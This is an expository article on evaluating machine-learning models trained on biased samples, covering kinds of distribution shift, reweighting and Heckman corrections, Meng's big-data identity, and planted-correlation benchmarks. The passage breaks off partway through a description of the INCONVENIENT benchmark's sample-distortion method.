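# Testing AI Systems under Distribution Shift: Training on a Biased Sample and Testing on Deployment Conditions

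## The protocol and the kinds of distribution shift

A machine-learning model finds regularities in a set of examples and uses them to predict new cases. Distribution shift is a systematic difference between a model's training examples and the cases it is later used on. Classical machine-learning theory and most routine accuracy tests assume that no such difference exists. In a test under distribution shift, the experimenter deliberately trains the model on a sample that does not represent the population it is meant for, then scores it on data that do.

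Suppose a research hospital trains a model to outline brain tumours on MRI scans. Its scanner has a strong magnet (3 tesla), and most of its patients are elderly. A health service then installs the model in clinics across the country, where 1.5-tesla scanners are normal and patients are of all ages. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) work through a similar hypothetical case in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. The clinics' images differ in quality from the hospital's, and their patients differ in age, which affects the size and appearance of the brain and the mix of tumours. The hospital will notice neither problem if it checks the model only on more of its own scans.

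The case is invented, but the practice it illustrates is common. *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a review of clinical AI, cites a figure of 70–90% for the share of US training cohorts that come from three states: New York, California and Massachusetts. Data like these form a convenience sample, a biased sample that arose because its cases were cheap or easy to collect. "Biased" here means that some cases had a better chance of being included than their share of the population warrants, and does not imply prejudice.

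### The steps of the protocol

1. Fix the target: decide which population of cases the model has to serve, and set aside a test sample from it.
2. Get a biased training sample, either by selecting cases with a rule that favours some over others or by taking data that are already lopsided, such as one hospital's records.
3. Train the model, and tune it, without using any target data.
4. Score the model on the target test sample.
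5. Train a reference model on representative target data, score it on the same test sample, and compare. (Without it, nobody can tell a damaging sample from a target that is simply hard.)

The closest published match is *INCONVENIENT* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark that treats each of 200 tabular datasets (rows of cases, columns of features) as a population. It keeps half of each dataset's rows for testing and draws unrepresentative training samples from the other half. The model builder gets no information about how the sample is biased.

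Designs differ most in step 3, tuning, though the differences are easy to miss. Tuning means trying several settings of a model and keeping whichever scores best on a validation set, a slice of data reserved for that purpose. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues take the validation set from the biased sample itself, so a model that has learned the bias will still score well at this stage. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts across hospitals, cameras, regions and other conditions, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tune on a validation set with its own shift. For wildlife photographs, the training, validation and test images all come from different camera traps. Both choices are defensible, since some developers have only one hospital's records, as in the design of Rezaeimanesh and colleagues, while others can borrow records from a second hospital, which is closer to WILDS. But the WILDS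 design gives the developer some warning of what a shift does, so scores from the two designs aren't directly comparable.

### Source, target and expected loss

Write $X$ for the input (a scan, a row of a table, a sentence) and $Y$ for the outcome to predict. The source distribution $P_S(X,Y)$ is the one the training data come from, and the target distribution $P_T(X,Y)$ is the one on which somebody tests or uses the model. A loss function $\ell$ assigns a penalty to each wrong prediction. The expected loss of a model $f$ is its average penalty over a distribution:

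$$R_S(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_S}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big], \qquad R_T(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_T}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) calls $R_T$ the target risk. A hospital would want to know $R_T$ before buying the model, but an ordinary test estimates $R_S$.

The two can differ widely even when nothing about the disease has changed. Suppose the tumour model fails on 5% of scans from patients over 60 and on 20% of scans from everyone else. At a hospital where 80% of patients are over 60, it fails on 8% of scans overall. In a country where only 30% of patients are over 60, it fails on 15.5%. The model and its error rate in each age group are the same in both places.

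Two patients with indistinguishable scans can have different diagnoses, because they differ in some way that nobody recorded or because someone mislabelled one of them. For these reasons, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) assumes that $Y$ is random even when $X$ is known, instead of making the simpler assumption that every input has a single correct answer. Because $Y$ is random, even the best possible model usually has some loss.

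### Covariate, label and concept shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$, and the main kinds of shift differ in which factor stays put.

- **Covariate shift:** $P_S(X)\neq P_T(X)$ while $P_S(Y\mid X)=P_T(Y\mid X)$. The inputs change in frequency, but a given input means what it always meant. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) has the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that trains on photographs and then meets cartoons.
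- **Label shift:** $P_S(Y)\neq P_T(Y)$ while $P_S(X\mid Y)=P_T(X\mid Y)$. The outcomes change in frequency, but each outcome looks the same as before. In winter more of a clinic's patients have flu, and flu has the same symptoms.
- **Concept shift:** $P_S(Y\mid X)\neq P_T(Y\mid X)$. The same input now calls for a different answer. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of tests for language models, offers the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a review of mascara.

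These definitions overlap because label shift can also change $P(Y\mid X)$. For example, suppose 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people have a symptom. Where one person in ten is sick, about 47% of those with the symptom have the disease. Where one in a hundred is sick, about 7% do. This is pure label shift, since the symptom rates among sick and healthy people are the same in both places, but $P(Y\mid X)$ still changes substantially. The table of shifts in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) records this in general form. It therefore makes sense to reserve "concept shift" for changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ that a change in the frequency of outcomes cannot explain.

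Which assumption is plausible depends partly on what causes what. Castro and colleagues point out that melanoma causes the look of a skin lesion, so label shift is natural to expect when melanoma becomes rarer. A radiologist's outline of a tumour, by contrast, is produced from the scan. If the mix of patients changes, the rule from scan to outline should stay the same, which is covariate shift. Sending the scans to radiologists with a different outlining policy changes that rule, which is concept shift.

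The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Lemberger and Panico (2020) call label shift "prior shift" in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, and Castro and colleagues call it "prevalence shift". More confusingly, the survey of language-model tests uses "label shift" for a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, which is concept shift under the definitions above.

Real data seldom involve only one kind of shift. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) uses skin images from clinics in the United States as its source data and images from a tele-dermatology service in Australia and New Zealand as its target data. The two sets differ in cameras, patients, seasons and disease prevalence.

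### How many cases, which cases, and how well recorded

An experimenter who wants to make training data worse has three different things to vary, and only two of them produce a shift.

Take the number of cases first. A small random sample is noisy, but it comes from the right distribution. Lemberger and Panico give the standard guarantee: with $m$ training cases, a model's true expected loss exceeds its loss on the sample by at most a constant times

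$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

with confidence $1-\delta$, where $d$ measures how rich the family of candidate models is. Four times the data roughly halves the gap. The catch is that the guarantee covers only the distribution the sample came from. More scans from the research hospital bring the model closer to the best one for that hospital, whatever happens elsewhere. Pollsters learned this in 1936, when the *Literary Digest* collected more than two million postal responses, largely from its own readers and from owners of cars and telephones, and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. George Gallup's organisation polled about 50,000 people and called the election correctly.

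Which cases get in is a matter of the selection mechanism, the rule that fixes each case's chance of entering the sample. Castro and colleagues mark the cases that got in with $S=1$, so that

$$P_S(X,Y)=P(X,Y\mid S=1), \qquad P_T(X,Y)=P(X,Y).$$

(The subscript $S$ on the left still means "source".) If the chance of selection depends on $X$ alone, $P(Y\mid X)$ is unchanged and the result is covariate shift. If it depends on $Y$ alone, $P(X\mid Y)$ is unchanged and the result is label shift. If it depends on both, the sample can contain relations that the population lacks. Suppose a hospital admits people only for diabetes or an inflamed gallbladder. Every inpatient without diabetes then has an inflamed gallbladder, so among inpatients diabetes appears to protect against gallbladder trouble. A model trained on their records will learn this spurious correlation, which holds in the source data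 but not in the target. Importance weighting counts each training case in proportion to how much more common it is in the target. Whether it can correct the bias depends on which of these selection mechanisms produced the sample.

Selection can also leave people in the data but hide their outcomes. A lender learns who repays only among the applicants it approved, and a hospital learns test results only for the patients it tested. Ulichney and Coston address this problem, known as selective labels, together with covariate shift, because both problems often affect medical decision tools.

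Distribution shift can also come from how features are recorded. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true features $X$ from the recorded features $X^*$. Its running example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, people may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a broken table join in the data pipeline may have failed to match some users to their listening history and filled in zeros, in which case nobody's behaviour has changed. The recorded inputs can look the same in both cases. Under the fault, though, the zeros now include many contented listeners, so $P(Y\mid X^*)$ changes although $P(Y\mid X)$ does not, and the fault appears as concept shift.

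The way data are recorded can vary even when nothing is faulty. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, note that clinical staff decide which tests to order and when, and that these habits differ between hospitals and countries. Two equally ill patients can therefore have quite different records. The weaker scanner in the opening example is also a change in how data are recorded.

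### Constructed, natural and deployment shift

So far the kinds of shift describe what changes. It matters at least as much who, if anyone, arranged the change.

In a constructed shift, the experimenter creates the difference by selecting or altering data. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues constructed their training samples by selection. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for trajectory-prediction models, also uses selection. It re-divides an existing collection of scenarios, so format and quality stay fixed and only the chosen difference varies. Adding noise or fog to photographs creates a shift by alteration. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift "synthetic" when it involves modified images. That class is narrower, since a constructed shift can consist entirely of unaltered data.

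A natural shift is a difference that existed in the data before the experiment, for instance between hospitals or between years. The benchmark builder chooses which hospitals go on each side of the split but doesn't control how they differ. Several things usually differ at once, as with the skin images, so a drop in accuracy has no single obvious cause.

Deployment shift is the difference between a model's training data and the cases it is used on. It differs from natural shift, though much of the literature treats them as the same. A natural-shift benchmark needs outcomes for every test case, whereas in deployment the outcomes often arrive late or never. For example, a loan takes months to default, and a fraud may never be discovered. Benchmark datasets are also selected. Koh and colleagues included in WILDS only datasets on which the shift substantially hurt standard models. That is reasonable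 for a benchmark meant to encourage better methods, but the average performance drop across WILDS is therefore not an estimate of the average drop in deployment.

More realistic shifts therefore tend to give the experimenter less control. An experimenter who constructs a shift knows exactly what changed, but may have changed something that never changes in practice. A deployment shift is fully realistic, but often nobody knows what changed or even what the system's score is.

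### Neighbouring tests, and two questions

The usual way to test a model is to shuffle the data, train on one part and score the model on the rest. Both parts then have the same distribution, apart from chance differences. A random split is good for detecting whether a model has memorised its examples, but it cannot detect a biased sample because the test data has the same bias as the training data.

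Adversarial testing also departs from the training distribution, because the tester searches for inputs that make the model fail, such as tiny changes to an image or prompts written to coax a harmful reply out of a chatbot. How often the tester finds such inputs depends on skill and effort, and has no fixed relation to how often they occur in deployment. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows formally that, without an assumption linking test prompts to deployment prompts, a test that finds no failures implies nothing about deployment. Step 1 of the protocol above is meant to supply this link by naming the population the test sample has to represent.

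Judging whether the test succeeds requires evidence on two questions. The first is how much of a drop in score comes from the biased sample and how much comes from a harder target, a noisier record or the rules for tuning. The second is whether the score predicts how the model will perform in use, which is called predictive validity. A test can separate the causes of a drop well and still have poor predictive validity. For example, an experimenter might perfectly isolate the effect of one reversed correlation, but in a sample that no hospital would have collected.

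## When a biased sample can be corrected and when it cannot

To correct a biased sample, a statistician has to undo the selection mechanism, so success depends heavily on what is known about that mechanism. In an invented example, simple reweighting removes one bias, but no analysis of the sample could detect another.

A health service wants to predict whether a patient has an infection ($Y=1$) from whether they have a cough ($X=1$). Half of its patients have a cough. The infection is present in 80% of patients with a cough and 30% of those without, so 55% of all patients have it. Two organisations collect records from the same 2,000 patients. A testing centre sees 90% of the patients with a cough but only 10% of the others, who have little reason to come. A teaching hospital prefers puzzling cases, so it keeps records for 80% of the patients whose symptoms are misleading (a cough without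 the infection, or the infection without a cough) and 20% of the rest.

| | All patients | Testing centre | Teaching hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough, infected | 800 | 720 | 160 |
| Cough, not infected | 200 | 180 | 160 |
| No cough, infected | 300 | 30 | 240 |
| No cough, not infected | 700 | 70 | 140 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Infected, of all | 55% | 75% | 57% |
| Infected, of those with a cough | 80% | 80% | 50% |
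| Infected, of those without | 30% | 30% | 63% |

Write $s=1$ for a patient whose record enters the sample and $s=0$ for one whose record does not. (This is the $S$ of the previous section, in lower case to keep it apart from the subscript for "source".)

### Selection that depends only on the inputs

At the testing centre, selection depends on the cough and nothing else, so $P(s=1\mid x,y)=P(s=1\mid x)$. Bayes' rule then links the sample to the population:

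$$P(x,y\mid s=1)=\frac{P(s=1\mid x)}{P(s=1)}\,P(x,y).$$

The centre takes in half of all patients, so coughing patients appear in its records at 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times their proper share, and the others at 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times theirs. Importance weighting multiplies each case by the inverse of that factor:

$$w(x)=\frac{P(s=1)}{P(s=1\mid x)}.$$

With these weights, the average loss on the sample has the same expected value as the loss in the population:

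$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\mid s=1\big]=\sum_{x,y}w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\,P(x,y\mid s=1)=\sum_{x,y}\ell(f(x),y)\,P(x,y)=R_T(f).$$

Here the weights are 0.556 for a patient with a cough and 5 for a patient without one. The centre's 720 infected coughers now count as 400 and its 30 infected non-coughers as 150. That makes 550 out of 1,000, so the estimated prevalence drops from 75% to the correct 55%.

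The derivation needs two conditions. The first is that $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same in the sample as in the target, which holds here because the centre's intake does not depend on the infection itself. The second is that every kind of case in the target had some chance of being selected. If the centre had turned away everyone without a cough, calculating the weight for those patients would require dividing by zero and, more importantly, the centre would have no data on how many of them are infected. Anywhere from none to all of them could be, so the overall prevalence could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

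Even when both conditions hold, weighting makes an estimate noisier. After weighting, half of the total rests on just 100 patients. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which comes to 360 for the centre's 1,000 records. With selection rates of 99% and 1%, it would be about 40. Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, describe the general problem: reweighting is attractive because it is right in the limit of infinite data, but with a finite sample and strong selection its estimation errors are large.

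### Selection that depends on the outcome too

In the teaching hospital's records, 50% of patients with a cough have the infection, compared with 63% of those without one, so a cough looks mildly protective when the opposite is true. A model trained on these records will predict an infection for every patient without a cough, and in the population that prediction will be wrong for 70% of them.

An obvious check, comparing prevalence with official figures, would miss this. In the records, 57% of patients are infected, close to the true 55%, so the sample would probably seem fine.

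In a different population, 46% of patients might have a cough, with 50% of those patients and 63% of the rest infected. A hospital that recorded a random 35% of that population would get the same proportions as the teaching hospital. No one could tell the two situations apart from the records, and collecting more records in the same way wouldn't help, because both samples would settle on the same proportions. Statisticians say that the relation in the population is not identifiable from the sample. More generally, for any selection rule $r(x,y)$ that gives every case some chance of being recorded, a population proportional to $P(x,y\mid s=1)/r(x,y)$ would have produced this sample.

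Unlabelled data from the target, meaning inputs without outcomes, don't solve the problem either. Suppose the hospital learns that half of all patients have a cough, compared with 46% in its records. It can give coughing patients slightly more weight, which changes the estimated prevalence from 57.1% to 56.6%. But the reversal remains, because weights that depend only on $X$ cannot change $P(Y\mid X)$.

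Knowing the selection rule would help. If the hospital had recorded its rates of 20% and 80%, weights of 1.75 and 0.44 would restore all four cells of the table. *Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (2019) develops this idea for a broad class of selection rules that violate covariate shift. It proves that, after the correction, a learner's error bounds shrink at a rate of the same order as with unbiased data.

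Selection on the outcome alone is also easier to correct. Suppose a clinic recorded infected patients at one rate and uninfected patients at another, whatever their symptoms. Coughs would still be as common among the infected (73%) and the uninfected (22%) as in the population. If half of all patients are known to cough, solving $0.727p+0.222(1-p)=0.5$ gives a prevalence $p$ of 55%. This is label shift, and unlabelled data are enough to correct it here.

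Rezaeimanesh and colleagues rule out all of these remedies in their benchmark, which withholds unlabelled data from the population as well.

### From Heckman's correction to estimated weights

Economists ran into the hard case early, because wages are on record only for people who have jobs. People who could earn little are more likely to stay out of work, partly for reasons that no survey records. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, showed that this bias has the same form as the bias from leaving a relevant variable out of a regression. The remedy is to estimate the missing variable and put it back. SAS's *The QLIM Procedure*, the manual for a piece of statistical software, has the formula, which in slightly different notation is

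$$\mathbb{E}(y\mid x,s=1)=x'\beta+\rho\sigma\,\lambda(v'\gamma),\qquad \lambda(t)=\frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}.$$

Here $x'\beta$ is the ordinary regression, $v$ holds the variables that influence selection, and $\gamma$ holds their coefficients. The functions $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the normal density and cumulative distribution. The parameter $\rho$ is the correlation between the unmeasured influences on selection and those on the outcome, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the unmeasured influences on the outcome. If $\rho=0$, the extra term is zero. The analyst first models who gets selected, using data on everyone, including people without a recorded wage, and computes $\lambda$ for each selected person. The analyst then regresses the outcome on $x$ and $\lambda$.

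Heckman's method can therefore correct for selection on unmeasured variables, which importance weighting can't. It does so by assuming a linear model with normally distributed errors. If the errors have some other distribution, the added term has the wrong shape, and the correction may leave some bias or add more.

Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, brought the problem into machine learning and concentrated on selection that depends only on $X$. Zadrozny justified this focus by arguing that a classifier is built to predict well, so its builder can add to $X$ whatever drove the selection. To predict a treatment's side effects, for example, the builder should include the facts doctors use to decide who gets the treatment, even if those facts have no effect on side effects. When selection depends on both $X$ and $Y$ and no extra variables are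 available, Zadrozny concludes that nobody can learn the relation between $X$ and $Y$ from the sample.

Zadrozny also asked which learning methods suffer when selection depends on $X$ alone. Some, such as logistic regression, depend only on $P(Y\mid X)$ when given enough data, and this kind of selection leaves $P(Y\mid X)$ unchanged. Others depend on how common each input is, including naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class. Zadrozny trained both kinds on samples from a census dataset in which people under 30 were nine times as likely to appear as older people, and tested them on the full population. The gap between biased and unbiased training shrank for logistic regression as the samples grew, but the error of naive Bayes rose as it was given more of the biased data. Decision trees did well, although Zadrozny's analysis had classed them as vulnerable.

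The result for logistic regression assumes that the true relation has the logistic form. If it doesn't, the model fits best where the training data are densest, and selection on $X$ changes where that is.

A biased sample can give a misleading error rate even when a model learns the right rule from it. From the testing centre's records, a model would learn to predict an infection whenever there is a cough, which is also the best rule for the population. That rule is wrong 21% of the time on the centre's records but 25% of the time in the population. Zadrozny concludes that correcting for selection matters more in evaluation than in training, because an average loss always depends on the mix of cases, as it did for the tumour model.

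In practice, the selection rates usually have to be estimated. In *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008) estimate them from a large unlabelled sample that is drawn from the population and includes the labelled cases. In the cough example, this sample would show 1,000 patients with a cough and 1,000 without. The centre tested 900 of the first group and 100 of the second, which gives rates of 0.9 and 0.1. With real features, often no two cases match exactly, so similar cases have to be grouped and one rate estimated per group. Cortes and colleagues use the leaves of a decision tree as the groups.

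They then bound the harm from errors in these estimates. For a family of methods that includes support vector regression, the difference in expected loss between training with the true weights and training with estimated ones shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$B^2\sqrt{\frac{\log m'}{n_0}},$$

where $m'$ is the number of distinct inputs in the training sample, $n_0$ is how often the rarest of them occurs in the unlabelled data, and $B$ is the largest inverse selection rate, true or estimated. At the testing centre $B$ is about 10, so the factor $B^2$ is about 100. Groups that seldom entered the sample are expensive in this bound, and they are the groups for which the correction matters most.

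In experiments by Cortes and colleagues on nine regression datasets, training with either the true weights or the decision-tree estimates gave a lower error than training without weights on every dataset. Kernel mean matching, a rival technique that picks weights so that the average features of the training cases match those of the unlabelled cases, increased the error on four. On California housing data, the normalised squared error was 0.395 without weights, 0.360 with the true weights, 0.375 with the decision-tree estimates and 0.595 with kernel mean matching. The gains are probably larger than a typical user would see, because Cortes and colleagues tried ten selection rules per dataset and reported the one for which the true weights helped most. The failures of kernel mean matching are stronger evidence than the gains, since they occurred even though the selection rules were chosen to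 favour weighting.

### Why a large biased sample can be worth very little

More data do not cure bias, as the *Literary Digest* found out. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, put the trade-off between quantity and quality into an exact identity. Take a population of $N$ people, a sample containing a fraction $f=n/N$ of them, and any quantity $G$, such as whether a person voted for a certain candidate. The error of the sample mean is the covariance between $s$ and $G$ across the population, divided by $f$. Since $s$ is either 0 or 1, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, and so

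$$\bar G_{\text{sample}}-\bar G_{\text{population}}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,G)}{f}=\rho_{s,G}\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma_G.$$

The first factor, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, measures how strongly being in the sample correlates with the value of $G$. The second depends on the share of the population that the sample covers, and the third, $\sigma_G$, measures how much $G$ varies from person to person. The identity follows from algebra alone and needs no assumption about probability, as long as the recorded values are true.

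Random sampling keeps $\rho_{s,G}$ tiny, at about $1/\sqrt N$. Self-selection doesn't, and then even a small correlation does great damage. Ignoring the sign of the error, a biased sample is worth about as much as a random sample of size

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{1}{\rho_{s,G}^2}.$$

From a large 2016 election study, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and reporting a vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, responses from 1% of the electorate, or 2.3 million people, are worth about 400 random ones. This figure measures the damage from bias, whereas the 360 above measured only the noise that weights add. It depends on the share of the electorate that responds rather than the number of responses, so with the same correlation, 2.3 million responses from an electorate a tenth of the size would be worth about 4,400 random ones.

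By the same formula, the testing centre's 1,000 unweighted records estimate prevalence about as well as six randomly sampled patients would. Correct weights raise that number to the 360 computed earlier. In the teaching hospital's records, the correlation between selection and infection is only about 0.03, so they are a decent guide to prevalence even though they reverse the relation between cough and infection. Meng stresses that data quality always depends on the purpose, and these records are a rather extreme example.

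During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could check survey estimates of vaccine uptake against the doses counted by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with that count. A survey run through Facebook had about 250,000 responses a week, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000 per wave, and a panel run by Axios and Ipsos had about 1,000. By mid-May 2021 the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points, Household Pulse by 14 and the Axios-Ipsos panel by 4.2. The panel's 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a chart and far from the CDC figure. In April its weekly estimates were about as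 accurate as those from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

Ordinary selection on measured traits is part of the explanation. The Facebook survey had too few people without a college degree, who were less likely to have had the vaccine, and its weights ignored education. But Household Pulse weighted on education and race. Only 14% of its respondents had no schooling beyond high school, and weighting raised that share to the correct 39%, yet its estimate was still 14 points off. Most likely, the people who answered differed from people of the same age, race and education who didn't, in ways correlated with vaccination. Weighting on measured traits cannot correct for that, just as it could not correct the teaching hospital's records.

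Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped run the Facebook survey, objected in *Big data, big problems*. They agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination, but said that its purpose was to detect trends and compare places, for which a steady bias does little harm. By early May, its ranking of the states by vaccination had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the CDC's. In their simulations, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states as accurately that summer. They also pointed out that Meng's identity does not account for people who misreport their own vaccination.

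This is a fair defence of the rankings. It works less well for trends, because the survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 points in May, exaggerating the rise in vaccination as well as its level. The Facebook-based survey was also inaccurate in India, where *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that it had an average error of 37% with a median of 25,000 responses, compared with 14% for a designed survey of about 2,700.

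This applies to machine learning too, because a model's loss on a test set is a sample mean. With the loss in place of $G$, Meng's identity gives the error in the measured loss. More test scans from the research hospital would narrow the error bars without correcting the bias.

### Estimating the target loss before deployment

A hospital that is considering someone else's model usually has records of its own patients but no outcomes to score the model against. Outcomes at the source hospital may be patchy too, because of selective labels. Ulichney and Coston combine corrections for both problems. Let $D=1$ if a source patient's outcome is on record, let $L=\ell(f(X),Y)$ be the model's loss on a patient, and let $\pi_S(X)$ be the chance that a source patient with features $X$ has a recorded outcome. They make four assumptions:

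- Among source patients with the same $X$, whether an outcome is on record has nothing to do with what the outcome is.
- $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same at the source and the target.
- Every kind of source patient has at least some minimum chance of a recorded outcome.
- No kind of patient is more than a fixed number of times commoner at the target than at the source.

Under these assumptions,

$$R_T(f)=\mathbb{E}_S\big[a(X)\,b(X)\,D\,L\big]=\mathbb{E}_T\big[\mu(X)\big].$$

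Here $a(X)$ is the frequency of patients with features $X$ at the target divided by their frequency at the source, $b(X)$ is $1/\pi_S(X)$, and $\mu(X)$ is the average loss among source patients with features $X$ and a recorded outcome. The middle expression applies importance weighting twice, once for the change of hospital and once for the missing outcomes. The right-hand expression is the average of the predicted loss, $\mu(X)$, over target patients.

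Either formula would do if its ingredients were exact. Since they are estimates, Ulichney and Coston use both:

$$\widehat R_T=\frac{1}{n_T}\left[\sum_{\text{target}}\hat\mu(X_i)+\sum_{\text{source},\,D_i=1}\hat w(X_i)\big(L_i-\hat\mu(X_i)\big)\right].$$

The first sum is the predicted loss over the $n_T$ target patients. The second checks the predictions against the losses actually observed at the source, with weights $\hat w$ that correct for both kinds of selection, and adds back whatever the predictions missed. They fit $\hat\mu$ and $\hat w$ on separate data from those they average over. The remaining bias then depends on the error in the predictions multiplied by the error in the weights, so two moderately good estimates can give a very good one. (The general technique is known as double machine learning.)

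They tested the method on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. The source hospital had a roughly average mix of patients. Of the three target hospitals, one had younger patients and more African Americans, one had more white patients, and one had older patients. In the main experiment the patients were real but the outcomes and the gaps in the records were simulated, so the estimates could be compared with the true target loss. The combined estimator had the least bias at all three targets, but its advantage in total error was less clear. Correcting only for the difference in patients gave about the same total error at the first target, as did correcting only for missing outcomes at the second. At the third, the uncertainty was too wide to tell which method was best.

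The next experiment used real laboratory results, such as blood markers of heart strain. For the heart-strain marker, the combined estimate of the loss at two of the targets was well above the loss observed at the source, so a buyer who relied on the source figure might have been too optimistic. The experiment shows that the estimated loss depends on the choice of correction. It can't show which estimate is right, because the true loss is unknown without the outcomes of patients who never had the test.

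Further simulations examined what happens when each assumption is violated in turn. The combined estimator performed reasonably well when some patients had no recorded outcomes or when the target contained many patients of a kind that was rare at the source. Every method became increasingly biased when an unrecorded factor influenced both who got tested and the result, or when $P(Y\mid X)$ differed at the target. Ulichney and Coston note that the assumptions ruling out these two problems cannot be tested with the available data. In intensive care, the unrecorded factor could be a visible sign of illness that leads a clinician to order a heart test but is never entered in the chart.

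## Tests that build the biased sample by design

Researchers cannot identify a hidden selection mechanism from the biased sample it produces. If they start with representative data, however, they can build a biased sample on purpose and measure how much such a mechanism reduces a model's performance. The clearest tests distort the training sample and leave the target data unchanged.

### Why the target stays fixed

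Comparison with a reference model shows how much of a drop in accuracy comes from the biased sample and how much from harder cases in the target. Suppose the brain-tumour model is right about 90% of scans at its research hospital and 80% of scans in the clinics, where a reference model gets 82% right. The biased sample then accounts for only 2 points of the 10-point drop, and harder cases account for the other 8.

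Write $f_S$ for the model trained on source data and $f_T$ for the reference model. The increase in loss then splits into two parts:

$$R_T(f_S)-R_S(f_S)=\big[R_T(f_S)-R_T(f_T)\big]+\big[R_T(f_T)-R_S(f_S)\big].$$

The first bracket is the performance lost by training on the wrong sample, and the second is the difference in difficulty. A test that trains on some hospitals and scores on others usually measures only the total on the left. To measure the first bracket alone, the experimenter has to score both models on the same target cases.

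### Planted correlations

Two image benchmarks made it standard to test models on spurious correlations that researchers had built into the data. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced the first, Colored MNIST, in 2019, using a well-known collection of handwritten digits. The model must decide whether a digit is below five. They gave a quarter of the digits the wrong label, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. They then coloured the digits so that colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in another, which makes colour a better predictor than shape. In the test set, colour matches the label only 10% of the time, so a model that relies on it does far worse than guessing.

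Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built Waterbirds in 2020 by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often over water and over land. This shift is milder than in Colored MNIST, where the test set reverses the correlation instead of removing it.

Both benchmarks now look easy. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) consider Colored MNIST too simple to represent real photographs and note that one method already reached 90.5% accuracy on the hardest group of Waterbirds images. Their replacement has 152,064 computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. In one version, nearly all the training bulldogs stand in a desert and nearly all the training Labradors on dirt, but every test bulldog stands on dirt. A standard classifier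 gets 72% of the test images right. In the hardest version, pairs of breeds swap pairs of backgrounds between training and testing, and the same classifier scores 47%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Lynch and colleagues labeled versions easy or hard based on how a standard classifier performed on them, and they offer no theory of why some combinations are harder. As with the deliberately hard datasets in WILDS, a score on the hard version doesn't indicate how much an ordinary spurious correlation lowers performance. INCONVENIENT has the same problem on a larger scale.

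### How INCONVENIENT distorts a sample

Rezaeimanesh and colleagues build biased samples of tabular data automatically. The task is to predict a number, such as a house price, in 80 of their 200 datasets, one of two classes in 39, and one of several classes in 81. They chose tables with meaningful column names to test whether a language model's general knowledge can make up for a misleading sample.

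For each dataset they fit a linear model to the whole training half, which gives every feature a coefficient: positive if the outcome rises with the feature, negative if it falls. They then look for a subset of the training cases in which a chosen coefficient is different. There are three kinds of distortion:

- **Amplification** makes the coefficient larger by a factor of between 1.15 and 5.
- **Attenuation** shrinks it to below a set fraction of its size, between 0.2 and 0.9.
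- **Sign reversal** turns a positive coefficient negative or the other way round.

The selection rule uses a property of linear models. Let $y_i$ be the outcome of case $i$ (0 or 1), $\hat p_i$ the probability that the fitted model gives it, and $x_{ij}$ its value on feature $j$. When a logistic regression fits a dataset as well as it can, the products $(y_i-\hat p_i)\,x_{ij}$ add up to zero. A case with a positive product pulls the coefficient up, one with a negative product pulls it down, and over the full dataset the pulls cancel. If only the cases that pull downwards remain, the coefficient falls. The influence score measures how hard a case pulls in the desired direction:

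$$I_i=\sum_{j\in F}(y_i-\hat p_i)\,x_{ij}\,w_j.$$

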